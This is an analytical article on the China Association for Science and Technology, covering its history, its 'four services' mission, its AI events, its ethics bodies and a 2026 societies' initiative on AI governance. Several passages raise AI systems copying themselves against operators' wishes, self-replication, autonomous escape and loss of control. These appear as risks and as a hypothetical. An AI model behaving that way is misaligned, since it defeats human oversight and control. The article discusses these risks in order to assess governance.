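# The "four services" mission of the China Association for Science and Technology and its framing of AI

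## What CAST is and where the four services come from

The China Association for Science and Technology (中国科学技术协会, CAST) is the national federation of China's scientific and engineering societies. It was founded in 1958, is based in Beijing and works under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. CAST and its member societies hold conferences, publish journals, run science museums, recommend people for prizes and advise government. CAST sums up its role as four "services" (四服务): to science and technology workers, to innovation-driven development, to public scientific literacy, and to decision-making by the Party and government. "Science and technology workers" is the official Chinese term for scientists, engineers and technicians. CAST's work on artificial intelligence falls under the same four services.

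### From merger to people's organization

CAST grew out of two bodies founded in 1950. The geologist Li Siguang headed a federation of specialist societies (全国科联), and the forestry scientist Liang Xi headed an association for spreading scientific knowledge (全国科普). In *中国科协发展的回顾与思考*, an insider's history of CAST, Wang Chunfa (2016) describes the popularizers as better organized and better known to the public, while the federation had more contacts abroad. During the Great Leap Forward, the federation took up popularization and the popularizers took up mass research. The Party groups of both bodies proposed a merger in August 1958, and a joint congress approved it on 23 September. Public science education has therefore been part of CAST from the start, as have the learned societies.

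The Cultural Revolution halted CAST's work, which resumed in 1977 and 1978. The second congress, in 1980, adopted the present name and the first charter. It took several more congresses to settle what kind of body CAST was. According to Wang, the 1980 charter defined it as a joint organization of scientists' mass bodies. The 1986 charter made it a mass organization of the scientists themselves and an "assistant" (助手) to the Party and government. The 1991 charter adopted the term "people's organization" (人民团体), which the Party leadership had applied to CAST in 1979. The term covers bodies, such as the trade unions and the women's federation, that each represent a social group under Party leadership and are neither ministries nor independent associations. The 1996 charter dropped "assistant" and called CAST a "bridge and link" (桥梁和纽带) between scientists and the Party and government.

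That formula survives in Article 1 of CAST's *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), the charter that its tenth congress adopted. Under Article 8, CAST is supposed to be a bridge in both directions. It spreads the Party's policies among scientists and organizes their study of Xi Jinping Thought, and it also passes their opinions and demands upward and defends their lawful rights. Wang says openly that CAST has never been merely a club for scientists' mutual benefit and self-discipline.

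The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes CAST more bluntly. Its introduction to an English translation of CAST's 2019 budget calls CAST a professional organization "run by the Communist Party", with a mission to spread Party values among scientists and to promote science and scientific literacy. The claim about Party control is hard to dispute. Article 4 of CAST's charter gives the leading role to a leading Party group (党组), a committee of senior Party members inside CAST that sets the organization's direction and ensures it follows Party policy. The Party's Central Secretariat oversees the group and, by Wang's account, hears its report every year and replies with instructions. The group's secretary holds the rank of minister. CSET's summary of the mission is less complete, because it omits advice to government and has little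 on industry, which account for two of the four services.

### Structure, size and leadership

CAST's members are organizations, and individuals join the societies and local bodies under it. To become a member, a national society needs legal registration, at least 1,000 individual members, full-time staff and a working Party organization. Under the charter, member societies must accept CAST's leadership and carry out its resolutions, and they cannot leave without its standing committee's approval. CAST can order a negligent society to reform, issue a warning, or expel it for a serious breach of the law or the charter.

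CAST has less control over the local associations. Provinces, cities and counties have their own, and each works under the leadership of the Party committee at its own level, with only "guidance" (指导) from the association above. Below them are branches in universities, hospitals, companies, research institutes and villages. A programme that CAST announces in Beijing may therefore depend, in each county, on how much the local Party committee cares about it.

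Wang counted 207 national societies and 3,215 associations at all levels at the end of 2015, with 13.63 million individual members in the national and provincial societies. By July 2026 that membership was close to 15 million, according to *履行桥梁纽带职责 服务科技强国建设* (Wen and Liu, 2026), a review of CAST's previous five years for the state news agency Xinhua. Wen and Liu also counted more than 22,000 societies under the supervision of CAST and its local associations. The members are a minority of the people CAST is meant to represent. In *韩启德主席在中国科协九大上的工作报告*, the president's report to the 2016 congress, Han Qide already put China's scientific and technical workforce at over 81 million.

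A national congress meets every five years and elects a national committee, which elects the president, the vice-presidents and a standing committee. A secretariat runs daily business. The leadership last changed on 11 July 2026, when the new committee elected Wang Guangqian, a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, as president. China Daily's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026) reports that the outgoing president, Wan Gang, received an honorary title.

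The more powerful post is probably first secretary of the secretariat, which He Junke took up on the same day, as Liu (2026) reported for Xinhua in *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席*. *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席* (Zhang, 2026), which gives the full list of appointments, also names him among the sixteen vice-presidents. Two days later he chaired a meeting of the leading Party group as its secretary, according to Gao (2026) in *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻“科协十一大”精神工作*. He Junke therefore heads both the Party group and the daily administration.

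### The four services in the charter

Article 2 of the 2021 charter sets out CAST's purposes (宗旨). It contains the four services and, directly after them, four aims.

| Service in Article 2 | In English | Corresponding aim |
|---|---|---|
| 为科技工作者服务 | Serving science and technology workers | The growth and improvement of scientific and technical talent |
| 为创新驱动发展服务 | Serving innovation-driven development | The flourishing and development of science and technology |
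| 为提高全民科学素质服务 | Serving the improvement of the whole people's scientific literacy | The popularization and spread of science and technology |
| 为党和政府科学决策服务 | Serving scientific decision-making by the Party and government | A fuller and more visible role for science and technology think tanks |

The charter does not explicitly make the pairings in the table, and it lists the aims in a different order. Three of the pairs have a precedent in a 2011 speech that Xi Jinping, then China's vice-president, gave to CAST's eighth congress for the Party leadership. In Wang's account, Xi tied the development of science to serving the economy and society, popularization to public literacy, and the growth of talent to serving scientists. The fourth pair, think tanks and decision-making, is an inference, though an easy one.

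The charter's chapter on tasks describes some of the work each service involves. For scientists, besides the two-way communication in Article 8, CAST gives awards and recommends people for advancement. For innovation, it organizes scientists to work on key technologies and move results into industry. The literacy work covers scientific knowledge, methods and what the charter calls the scientific spirit. For decision-making, CAST brings scientists into the drafting of national strategy, policy and law. Some tasks fall under more than one service, including international exchange and a duty to strengthen science and technology ethics.

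CAST's own term for all this is 职责定位, literally a "positioning of duties" and more naturally a "role". An analyst could also treat it as a theory of change, meaning the steps by which an organization expects its activities to produce its goals, but CAST does not use that term. Each service has a stated beneficiary or cause, and the aims describe a desired result, but the steps between them are missing. Any account of how, say, a series of public lectures leads to a more innovative economy is therefore the analyst's reconstruction and may not match what CAST's officials have in mind.

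CAST's *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), its rules for national societies, also requires each society to fulfil the same four services. The requirement covers specialist bodies such as the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence.

### How the wording changed

The list is fairly recent. In 1997 CAST described itself as the main channel for academic exchange, the main force in popularization, China's main representative in non-governmental scientific exchange, and a home for scientists. In 2005 it settled on "three services and one strengthening" (三服务一加强): serving economic and social development, public scientific literacy, and science and technology workers, and strengthening CAST itself. The five-year plan adopted by its 2011 congress, *中国科学技术协会事业发展“十二五”规划* (2011), still used this version. Wang credits "four services and one strengthening" to Shang Yong, who became CAST's Party secretary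 in 2014, so the change probably came between that year and the ninth congress in 2016.

Service to scientists moved from last place to first. "Economic and social development" narrowed to "innovation-driven development", the name of a national strategy. Advice to the Party and government became a service in its own right. The 2011 plan had already provided for a national science and technology "thought bank" (思想库), but under the heading of changing the country's pattern of economic growth. By 2016 CAST had created an institute for innovation strategy and was evaluating government policies on commission, so the new heading partly described existing work.

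At the 2016 congress the four services were part of the official theme, without the "strengthening", and Han called them both CAST's role and its core tasks. Han conceded that bureaucratic habits remained widespread and that CAST's ties with scientists were still not close enough. Listing service to scientists first was meant more to correct this weakness than to describe what CAST was doing at the time.

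*中国科协第十次全国代表大会精神传达提纲* (2021), a briefing on the tenth congress, records a theme that added a fifth service, to "building a community with a shared future for humanity" (构建人类命运共同体), Xi's phrase for China's vision of world order. But Xi's speech to the congress kept to four services and dealt with international cooperation in a separate sentence, as did the charter that delegates adopted on 30 May. The fifth service is best understood as a slogan for one congress. The lasting changes that year were the charter's new ethics duty and the addition of the leading Party group to its general provisions.

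The shared-future phrase also causes confusion because it belongs to another list of four. Wang Ting (2024), in *技术工具视角下的人工智能科普服务*, quotes a mission for science popularization (科普), which is to serve people's all-round development, innovation, the modernization of state governance, and the building of a community with a shared future for humanity. Wang Ting directs the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, a CAST unit, and both lists use the verb "serve" and include innovation. But the list Wang Ting quotes covers only popularization, which many bodies besides CAST carry out and which within CAST falls mainly under the service to public literacy. A document that gives popularization the task of serving state governance is therefore not a restatement of CAST's advisory role.

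### The 2026 congress

CAST's 11th congress opened on 8 July 2026, in a joint session with the national science awards and the meetings of China's two academies. Early that morning, Wen and Liu had mentioned the four services twice, once in their own summary of CAST's work and once in a statement they attributed to Xi, which repeats a sentence from his 2021 speech word for word. The statement shows that Xinhua still treated four as the authoritative number of services, but it is weaker evidence that Xi had decided anything new.

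Xi's address opening the congress, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话* (2026), put AI first among the frontier fields for major state research projects. Xi also asked for stronger governance of technology's ethics and safety, according to Xinhua's *为建设科技强国多立新功* (2026). Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership, then told CAST's organizations what the Party expected of them. China Education Daily's summary, *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026), lists four priorities, which are distinct from the four services: political guidance of scientists, work for the Party's central tasks, reform with wider coverage of emerging fields, and strict Party discipline.

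On 10 July the delegates adopted an amendment to the charter and a plan for 2026 to 2030. Gao (2026), in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕*, reports that the resolution on the amendment describes the changes only in general terms, as reflecting CAST's recent reforms and as something that should help it perform its bridge role. As reported, the resolution mentions neither the four services nor ethics. Searches turned up no copy of the amended charter, so it is unclear whether the passages on the four services and ethics changed, and the 2021 text is the latest available to quote.

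## How each service is applied to AI

When the organizers of AI events in 2026 explained what the events were for, they supplied many of the steps missing from CAST's charter. Their accounts also give some idea of how well each chain of steps works, although most of the published evidence covers only attendance or what participants produced. Public literacy is the only service with a measured outcome, and that measure is not specific to AI.

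### Scientists: the AI for Science congress

For many of the scientists and engineers the first service is meant to help, AI matters mainly as a research tool. Using AI to carry out or speed up research is usually called "AI for Science" (AI4S). At a conference on the subject, a plant biologist could learn which methods work and meet people with the models, data or money that the research needs. Using these methods and resources back at work should improve the biologist's research and, in time, career.

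The AI for Science congress (科学智能大会) took place in Beijing's Haidian district on 21 and 22 August 2026. According to a preview in the journal Science & Technology Review, *倒计时30天！15位院士任会议主席！2026科学智能大会前瞻* (2026), the AI for Science expert committee of "Academic CAST" (学术科协) provided academic guidance, the city and district governments provided support, and more than 20 national societies provided academic support. Most of the 21 societies it names represent people who might use AI rather than build it, such as the societies for botany, internal combustion engines and veterinary medicine, though the China Computer Federation is also on the list. The preview does not identify the committee's members, describe its guidance or name a host, but the contact address belongs to the Beijing AI for Science Institute, a research body founded in 2021.

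The stated purpose was to advance research, practical application and industrial development in the field. The technology outlet Zhidongxi reported in *AI4S八年积累迎来新节点，北京再落一子，抢跑科研范式变革下半场* (2026) that about 2,500 people attended, including nearly 50 members of China's two academies. The programme had two plenary and 14 parallel sessions. Some of the planned activities served researchers directly. Project teams could pitch to investors, and more than 100 young researchers could meet senior ones at a dinner.

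Speakers were franker about AI's limits than this programme might suggest. In Xinhua's report from the congress, *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026), the computer scientist Li Guojie warns that AI produces many plausible hypotheses, most of which nobody can verify. Xinhua's example is Google DeepMind's prediction of 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, of which experiments had confirmed fewer than 0.2 per cent. Zhang Lu's *2026智能大会在京开幕，科学智能加快走进科研核心环节* (2026) reports that the mathematician E Weinan, an early promoter of AI for Science, complained that judging research by published papers discourages free exploration.

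The congress also served local industry. Haidian used it to announce an industrial zone for AI for Science, and Beijing's science authorities published 16 model cases, 12 of them in Haidian. One of the 16 is a research platform that the institute built with DP Technology (深势科技), a company that turns the institute's methods into products. Zhang Linfeng chairs the institute and founded the company. These interests make it hard to say how much of any benefit comes from CAST, though they do not make the congress less useful to scientists. The evidence for the congress itself is limited to attendance. The model cases are the closest thing to reported results, and they include a chemistry laboratory at Tsinghua University that runs without staff from molecular design to characterization. But the city chose the cases, and Zhang Lu's report does not connect them with CAST's committee.

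CAST gave young researchers more to do at its annual meeting, which ran through July 2026. According to China Daily's preview, *Annual sci-tech meeting to host 118 themed forums in July* (2026), more than 100 societies were to co-organize the forums, and CAST had picked over 200 young researchers as academic secretaries to help plan them and write up the results. Each forum was to include "non-consensus topics" so that participants would argue instead of repeating agreed positions. Embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines, was among the keynote subjects.

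CAST seems to know that meetings alone prove little. *CAST's 2024 Milestones* (2025) presents it as an achievement that CAST cut the number of forums it hosts or co-hosts from 63 to 10 in five years.

### Innovation: taking AI to the grassroots

The second service supports innovation-driven development, which in practice means serving companies, industrial parks and farms. CAST reaches them through more than 40,000 grassroots bodies, including associations inside companies and parks, farmers' technical associations and rural research stations (科技小院). For AI, the reasoning is that small firms and farms lack the staff to find and test tools, so CAST brings tools, courses and volunteers to its local branches. The branches try the tools on real problems and report back what they need. Experts then adapt the tools, and firms that adopt them should become more productive or make better products.

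On 18 October 2026, the Beijing stop of a tour called "AI中国行" (roughly "AI across China") put the first of these steps into practice. CAST's Enterprise Innovation Service Centre ran it with the China Information Association and a national federation of rural technical associations. According to the centre's own account, *AI赋能科协基层组织行｜北京站* (2026), the event was meant to remove barriers between resources so that AI, scientific data and technical information reach the grassroots directly. In the morning, participants attended an international conference of AI scientists, toured an exhibition of industrial uses and discussed the digital services that local branches need. In the afternoon, they visited a computing centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heard four experts speak.

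Three of the four talks were about using AI in the oil and gas industry, in office tasks, and in companies that want to use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on a large scale. The other talk was on the safety of such agents, including technical methods and tools for governing them. This is a small sign that CAST's enterprise staff see safety as part of adopting AI. A manager who gives an agent access to company files needs to know how to restrict it, whatever the manager thinks about AI ethics.

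Just over 50 representatives attended. Even if each came from a different branch, that is only about one branch in 800, so the benefit depends almost entirely on what they passed on afterwards. The centre promises a "two-way flow", with tools and courses going to the branches and needs and good examples coming back. It reports no tool that a branch has adopted, and no firm that has saved money or launched a product as a result, which is not surprising four days after the event. Other stops on the tour may have produced more results. But CAST's general figures for this service are also mostly counts of activity. For 2024, it reported more than 6,000 new grassroots bodies and over 1,300 new technical standards issued by associations nationwide.

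### Literacy: teaching, tools and acceptance

The third service is for the whole population. It involves AI in three ways: teaching people about AI, using AI to teach science, and winning public acceptance for AI. Speakers at CAST's events often conflate these, but they need different kinds of evidence. Teaching people about AI should make them better at judging its answers, and using AI to teach science should help people learn more science than they otherwise would. Acceptance is a matter of attitudes, and it can rise without anyone understanding AI better.

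All three came up at the world conference on public science literacy in Beijing in September 2026, whose theme was science literacy for an "intelligent society". CAST's national museum, the China Science and Technology Museum, hosted it with a new World Public Science Literacy Organization (世界公众科学素质组织), Xinhua reported in *2026世界公众科学素质促进大会在北京开幕 李书磊出席并致辞* (2026). CAST had backed the founding of that organization in June, with 32 founding members from 21 countries, according to Xiao (2026) in *2026世界公众科学素质促进大会成果丰硕*. More than 500 people from 32 countries attended the conference. The Party's propaganda chief, Li Shulei, spoke at the opening, which suggests that the leadership cares about more than school science.

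**Teaching people about AI.** The conference closed with an initiative that puts AI and data literacy at the core of science literacy. In *答案易得，判断难求* (Gao and Fan, 2026), one speaker, the computer scientist Wang Yuanzhuo, says this should include asking good questions and checking the answers, since AI can invent facts and produce convincing fakes. Wang also asks what users should do with an answer that the AI marks as 58 per cent certain. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University, wanted people to understand that most current AI imitates intelligent behaviour by statistical prediction and does not understand or take responsibility as humans do. Zeng's talk also covered near-term and long-term risks and their global governance (Lin and Cai, 2026, *2026世界公众科学素质促进大会在京开幕*).

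At a forum during the conference, Gong Ke, a former president of the engineering federation, said that people should neither deify AI nor panic over an "AI threat". According to Guangming Online's *AI重构科学范式，全民科学素质如何跟上时代步伐？* (2026), Gong reasoned that AI is a human-made tool, that there is no evidence it can evolve by itself, and that its risks come from either errors built into the technology or misuse.

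Two years earlier Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at an ethics institute that CAST runs jointly with Fudan University, had argued nearly the opposite. In *人工智能科普及其问题* (2024), Yang wants popularizers to present AI as an agent, something that can act in an environment, instead of as a tool. Yang divides the subject into three layers: how AI works, its effect on the environment, including the water that data centres use, and its relation to humanity. The last layer includes superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Yang says superintelligence has moved from science fiction into science, and that the public should hear that AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton fear it could wipe out humanity. In July 2026 Yang led a Fudan report on the risks and ethics of the superintelligent age, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*.

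The disagreement affects what a museum or a teacher would tell people. If AI is only a tool, a course on hallucination (AI inventing facts) and misuse covers most of what the public needs. If it can act on its own, that course leaves out the largest risk. Yang's view gets some support from a researcher at the August congress, who told Xinhua that research agents can already read the literature, plan experiments, adjust them and analyse the results in a closed loop.

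A 2024 article by Wang Ting and two colleagues at CAST's popularization research institute describes uses for AI at each stage of teaching science to the public. In their scheme, AI suggests topics and drafts text, checks content for rumours, matches material to each reader's interests, and collects data on how audiences respond. By then, CAST's popularization platform had already worked with the company iFlytek on AI小科, an assistant that answers science questions and drafts articles and video scripts.

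Wang Ting and colleagues take hallucination seriously because popular science depends on accuracy. They fear that hallucinations and deepfakes will together produce pseudoscience that looks like popular science, and that popularizers who rely on AI will lose their skills and the public's trust. They call for training, ethics review of AI in popularization, and penalties for faked content. They are less careful about privacy, which they don't list among the risks even though they recommend video surveillance and facial emotion recognition to measure audience reactions.

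The evidence for the benefits is weak. The clearest figure in the article is a cut in the time to mark 40 tests, from three or four hours to between 30 and 40 minutes, but it comes from schoolteaching and measures speed. The article does not show that people learn more science when popularization uses AI. It may also matter that a state programme for developing AI paid for the research. By 2026, hopes had shifted towards wider access. The museum's director, Guo Zhe, said in *AI时代如何提升全民科学素质？* (Sun, 2026) that children in remote areas might soon learn through interactive AI tools. CAST plans simple, multilingual AI products for rural, elderly and low-income people and for developing countries, according to *中国科普，为何赢得世界目光* (Dai, 2026). It is too early to expect results from either plan.

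**Winning acceptance.** In the same programme that Sun reports, the engineer Xu Weilin said that innovation needs society's understanding, approval and acceptance, and that many advanced technologies had once gone unused because the public knew too little. This links the literacy service to the innovation service, because on this view people who understand a technology will accept and use it. Yang similarly worries that dystopian films make the public less willing to accept AI, but offers no survey or experiment to show that they do. The article's two aims also conflict, since telling people that AI might exterminate them is unlikely to make them welcome it. Yang would presumably answer that acceptance should rest on an accurate view of the risks.

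According to Lin and Cai, Elies Molins of the World Federation of Scientific Workers said at the conference that only a public that knows both the potential and the risks of technology can push decision-makers to regulate it strictly. On that view, a more literate public may well be harder to please. Wang Ting and colleagues cite a survey by the think tank 人民智库 in which most respondents supported both faster development of AI and more work on its risks.

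CAST's main measure of success, the share of citizens who are scientifically literate, does not separate out any of this. The share was 16.74 per cent in 2025, according to a report by CAST's popularization research institute cited in Guangming Daily's *今天，我们需要什么样的科学素质* (2026). Dai gives 19.36 per cent for urban residents and 12.02 per cent for rural ones, and adds that the gap had narrowed for two years running. An official of the institute told the September forum that the assessment covers scientific spirit and thinking, knowledge, methods and problem-solving.

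This figure is better evidence than attendance because it measures what people know and can do. But schooling also raises literacy, so CAST cannot claim the whole increase, and the institute that measures literacy belongs to CAST, which leads the work. The figure also doesn't measure whether people can spot a false answer from a chatbot. If future surveys follow the September initiative and count AI literacy, they will come closer to measuring that, but they will be harder to compare with earlier ones.

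### Decision-making: roadmaps, questions and advice

The fourth service is for the Party and government. Officials who fund research or write industrial policy need to know which problems matter and which can be solved, and CAST can ask its societies. The societies collect proposals from their members, experts select and combine them, and CAST publishes a list or sends a recommendation, which officials may or may not act on.

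In their five-year review for Xinhua, Wen and Liu mention three products of this kind. CAST gathers open problems in frontier science and emerging industries every year, its societies have drawn up technology roadmaps for 65 key fields, and it has studied the prospects of emerging and future industries for the 2026–2030 plan. Wen and Liu put all three in a section on innovation and economic development, and the review has no section on advice to government. The lists therefore seem to serve both officials who set priorities and researchers looking for problems to work on.

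AI very probably features in this work, but the published summaries do not show how much. Wen and Liu do not say which fields the 65 roadmaps cover. China Daily reported that CAST would unveil its 2026 list of major scientific questions and engineering challenges at the main forum of the July meeting, the one with the keynote on embodied AI, but the report did not include the items. Wen and Liu also do not mention any CAST survey of what scientists or the public think about AI, though a short review could easily leave one out. Such a survey would itself be useful advice, since CAST has better access to working scientists than most ministries do.

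The best-documented AI example from 2026 is policy advice aimed mainly at an international audience rather than at the Party and government. From 19 to 23 October the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, held its mid-term meeting in Beijing, with CAST, the national academies of sciences and social sciences, and the city government as co-organizers. Responsible AI was one of three themes, and more than 1,000 people from 88 countries and regions took part, according to Gao and Jin (2026) in *2026国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕*. CAST's president, Wang Guangqian, called for responsible AI, better rules for research ethics and a narrower digital divide, as Qianlong reported in *2026年国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕 王光谦贺军科殷勇出席* (2026). *国际科学理事会中期会员大会首次在京举行* (Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) reports that the organizers planned to pass the meeting's declaration to the United Nations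 through the council.

The firmest domestic figure is the 10,138 "high-quality" recommendations that CAST's societies made in 2024. CAST says that these and the new technical standards effectively supported decision-making, but not how many dealt with AI or were adopted by officials. A single AI policy traceable to a society's proposal would be stronger evidence of influence than the total. Influence may also run from China's leaders to CAST. Xi called for AI to empower scientific research on 8 July 2026, and two weeks later the preview of the AI for Science congress opened by quoting the phrase. Chinese scientists had promoted the idea since about 2018, so they may have helped to put it into Xi's speech, but CAST's published accounts do not show whether they did.

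## What CAST does about AI ethics and risk

None of the four services explicitly includes ethics. CAST's duty on ethics is part of one article in the charter's list of tasks. CAST carries out this duty mostly through research, advice and public statements, while universities, hospitals and other institutions decide whether individual projects may go ahead.

### The duty in the charter

The charter duties in CAST's 2019 budget, as CSET translates them, include strengthening self-discipline among scientists, improving the supervision of research integrity, and advancing "scientific ethics". This last phrase almost certainly translates 科学道德, literally "scientific morality", which mainly means honest conduct by researchers. Article 12 of the 2021 charter keeps that duty and adds another, to strengthen science and technology ethics (科技伦理), a broader policy category that covers research ethics,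 ethics review and the social risks of new technology, including AI. Readers of the English budget could therefore mistakenly conclude that CAST already had a duty covering AI ethics in 2019.

Under Article 12, CAST is to "strengthen" ethics, but the article sets out no procedure for doing so. The same sentence also covers promoting good academic conduct, publicizing outstanding scientists and practising socialist values. CAST's penalties for member societies do not apply to companies or university laboratories.

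When Party leaders speak to CAST about standards, they often mean how scientists behave. In his address to the 2026 congress, Cai Qi called for better governance of working style and academic conduct, which he listed under Party discipline, according to Xinhua's summary. Xi likewise added good academic conduct to the four services in a statement quoted by Wen and Liu. At the 2026 congress, Xi made a broader request about ethics and safety.

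### Integrity, review and safety

Chinese documents on science ethics often conflate three subjects that call for different kinds of work. Research integrity is about whether scientists are honest, for example whether they invent data or plagiarize. Ethics review is about whether a planned project is acceptable, which a committee usually decides before the project starts. The safety of advanced AI is about whether a powerful system does what people intend and stays under their control, which researchers have to check by testing the system and monitoring it after release.

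A laboratory can do well on research integrity, ethics review or AI safety without doing well on the others. For example, it could report its results honestly, obtain its ethics committee's approval, and still build a model that copies itself to other computers against its operators' wishes.

State rules govern ethics review. ShanghaiTech University's *科技伦理相关规范和准则* (2026), a list of rules for researchers, includes trial measures for ethics review from 2023 among its general rules. In 2026, ten government departments issued measures specifically for AI. At the University of Science and Technology of China's Suzhou institute, the ethics committee charter (2026) requires anyone planning a project that raises questions of AI ethics, an animal experiment or a clinical trial to apply for review in advance. Applications go to the institute's own committee, not to CAST.

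### The institute at Fudan

CAST's research on AI ethics and risk is concentrated at Fudan University in Shanghai, where the two organizations opened the CAST-Fudan Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future on 13 November 2022. The institute's *Institute Overview* lists eight full-time researchers, five postdoctoral fellows and 13 graduate students. The philosopher Wang Guoyu directs the institute. Besides AI, the staff study the ethics of medicine and neurotechnology, and they help teach a master's course in applied ethics.

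Much of the institute's AI work concerns medicine. It released a handbook on the ethics of AI-assisted medical imaging in 2023, and the science ministry has "formally accepted" its guidelines for AI in medical research and clinical practice. Acceptance could mean anything from receiving a commissioned report to adopting the guidelines as policy. The institute has also published advice in a journal for policymakers on regulating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

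Its most unusual product is Mirror (一鉴), an AI agent that supports ethics review. It developed Mirror with another research institute and piloted it at Fudan and an affiliated hospital. This is probably the closest CAST's ethics work comes to reviewing real projects. The institute says that ethics experts have strongly endorsed the tool, but gives no figures for how often Mirror misses a problem or flags a false one. Those figures matter because a busy committee may stop looking for problems that the software has not flagged.

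### The Ethics Society

CAST gained a second ethics body on 27 November 2026, when the China Science and Technology Ethics Society (中国科技伦理学会) was founded at Fudan. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued a directive on the governance of science and technology ethics. It called for a national ethics society to complete the network of social organizations in this field and strengthen academic support, according to Wen and Fan (2026) in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*. Wang Jinzhan, a member of CAST's secretariat, described the founding as carrying out a decision of the Party's leadership. The founding is therefore weak evidence of what CAST would have done on its own.

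The society was registered more than four and a half years after the directive, but it was active before then. According to Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025), it organized a national forum on ethics in the age of AI in November 2025, while still "in preparation". The joint institute and CAST's innovation-strategy academy co-hosted the forum, and Wang Jinzhan gave one of the opening speeches.

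CAST and the Ministry of Civil Affairs approved the society's registration, and CAST's notice *关于中国科技伦理学会登记成立的公告* (2026) names CAST as the supervising body (业务主管单位). The secretariat is at Fudan. The first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mei's background suits a society that will deal with AI, though its field also includes gene editing and brain-computer interfaces.

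Gao (2026) reports in *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长* that the society will identify recurring problems in research and innovation, and provide studies and advice for ethical norms, technical standards, policy and law. It will also teach ethics, promote good academic conduct and take part in international rule-making. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) also lists professional advice among its tasks.

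None of the published tasks gives the society power to approve a project, inspect a laboratory, delay the release of a model or punish a developer. Liu Yin (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, describes it as a voluntary, academic and non-profit body. The society could have a large effect on developers if it drafted a guideline or standard that a ministry chose to make compulsory, and this is probably its best chance of changing what they do.

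The governance scholar Jiang Xiaojuan told the society's first annual conference that science ethics has consensus but lacks action. In Liu Yin's account, Jiang argued that technology changes faster than the rules, and that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete standards for measuring compliance. Jiang wanted markets, social groups and citizens to share the work of governance, with the government controlling the most important prohibitions. It is sensible to judge the new society by whether it produces concrete standards, because a standard that a developer could fail would add more than another statement of principles.

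### The 2026 Societies' Initiative

CAST's fullest statement on AI risk is a set of principles titled *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (the 2026 Societies' Initiative). The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and 15 other organizations, convened by CAST, drafted it. It appeared in April 2026 and addresses scientific societies around the world. Its English title, "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance", wrongly suggests that a single world body issued it.

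The initiative has five headings. The first, on benefit, makes human well-being the guiding principle of academic research on AI. It calls for AI to help with global development problems and encourages research that produces examples of public benefit for others to copy. It also calls for respect for each country's history, social system and path of development, which leaves room for governments to disagree about what counts as a benefit.

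The second topic is safety. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and the English version uses "security" throughout, although much of the passage is about what AI safety researchers would call safety. The passage describes safety as a baseline (底线), a minimum that research and governance must meet. The English version's stated aim is to ensure that "AI always remains under human control". The Chinese differs slightly and calls for the technology's development to stay within the range that humans can control.

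They also call for putting "ethics first" (伦理先行), which means building ethical norms into every stage of AI research and making ethics review standardized and routine. They divide the risks into two groups:

- **Immediate risks:** abuse of algorithms, the spread of false information, privacy leaks and manipulation of models.
- **Potential systemic risks:** loss of control over AI, self-replication and autonomous escape.

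The initiative does not define the terms in the second group. AI safety researchers usually use "self-replication" to mean that a system makes working copies of itself without permission, and "escape" to mean that it gets out of the computing environment its operators confined it to. The initiative lists these dangers alongside privacy leaks and false information, which is significant given CAST's standing. A Chinese researcher who wants to study loss of control can now cite a text that CAST organized. But CAST's events also feature people who doubt such risks, such as Gong Ke.

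The initiative's remedies are less developed than its list of dangers. It proposes joint research and says that societies should "explore" systems for assessing, monitoring and warning of risks. It puts ethics review in the same paragraph as escape and self-replication, but a committee that reads a research proposal may be unable to know what a model will be able to do after training. To address those risks, developers need to test for dangerous abilities, secure their computers and decide in advance which results would make them stop, but the initiative sets no such threshold.

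The third heading, fairness, is largely about relations between countries. The drafters oppose technological hegemony, academic barriers and exclusive "small circles", a phrase Chinese officials often use for groups of countries led by the United States. They want developing countries to have more say over data, training and rules, and propose joint research and shared platforms to help them. These positions address real questions of justice, but they also closely match China's foreign policy.

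The fourth heading, cooperation, has the most definite institutional goal, which is to help create an international AI governance body within the United Nations framework. The societies can argue for this and provide evidence, but governments would have to agree to it. The heading also includes support for mutual recognition of standards and for using scientific evidence to guide AI rules.

Under the final heading, communication, the drafters ask societies to help the public understand both how far AI has developed and what its risks are. On research integrity, they ask for stronger ethical checks in academic publishing, a system of scholarly communication that others can audit and trace, and more discussion of how AI is changing research. A journal editor could act on the research integrity requests fairly easily, but they would do little to keep an advanced AI system under control.

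The initiative does not commit anyone to a measurable act. It includes no deadline, no request for progress reports and no body to check what societies have done. Setting up ethics review mechanisms comes closest, since an outsider could see whether a society had done so. The companies that train the most powerful models are not the initiative's direct audience. CAST could demand more of its own members, because its resolutions bind them. A resolution requiring each relevant society to publish a yearly account of its AI safety work would be much easier to check.

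In an early response, a CAST society for people who teach science to children and teenagers reposted the text on 13 April 2026. The society's introduction asked science educators to follow the initiative and keep to the ethical and safety baseline, while also promoting AI in young people's science education.

### The Fudan study of superintelligence

The Fudan institute's most detailed discussion of extreme AI risk is the July 2026 report led by Yang Qingfeng. It should not be read as CAST's position. Yang and colleagues published it in a Fudan series for a forum at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and the title page credits the joint institute and another Fudan centre but does not mention CAST.

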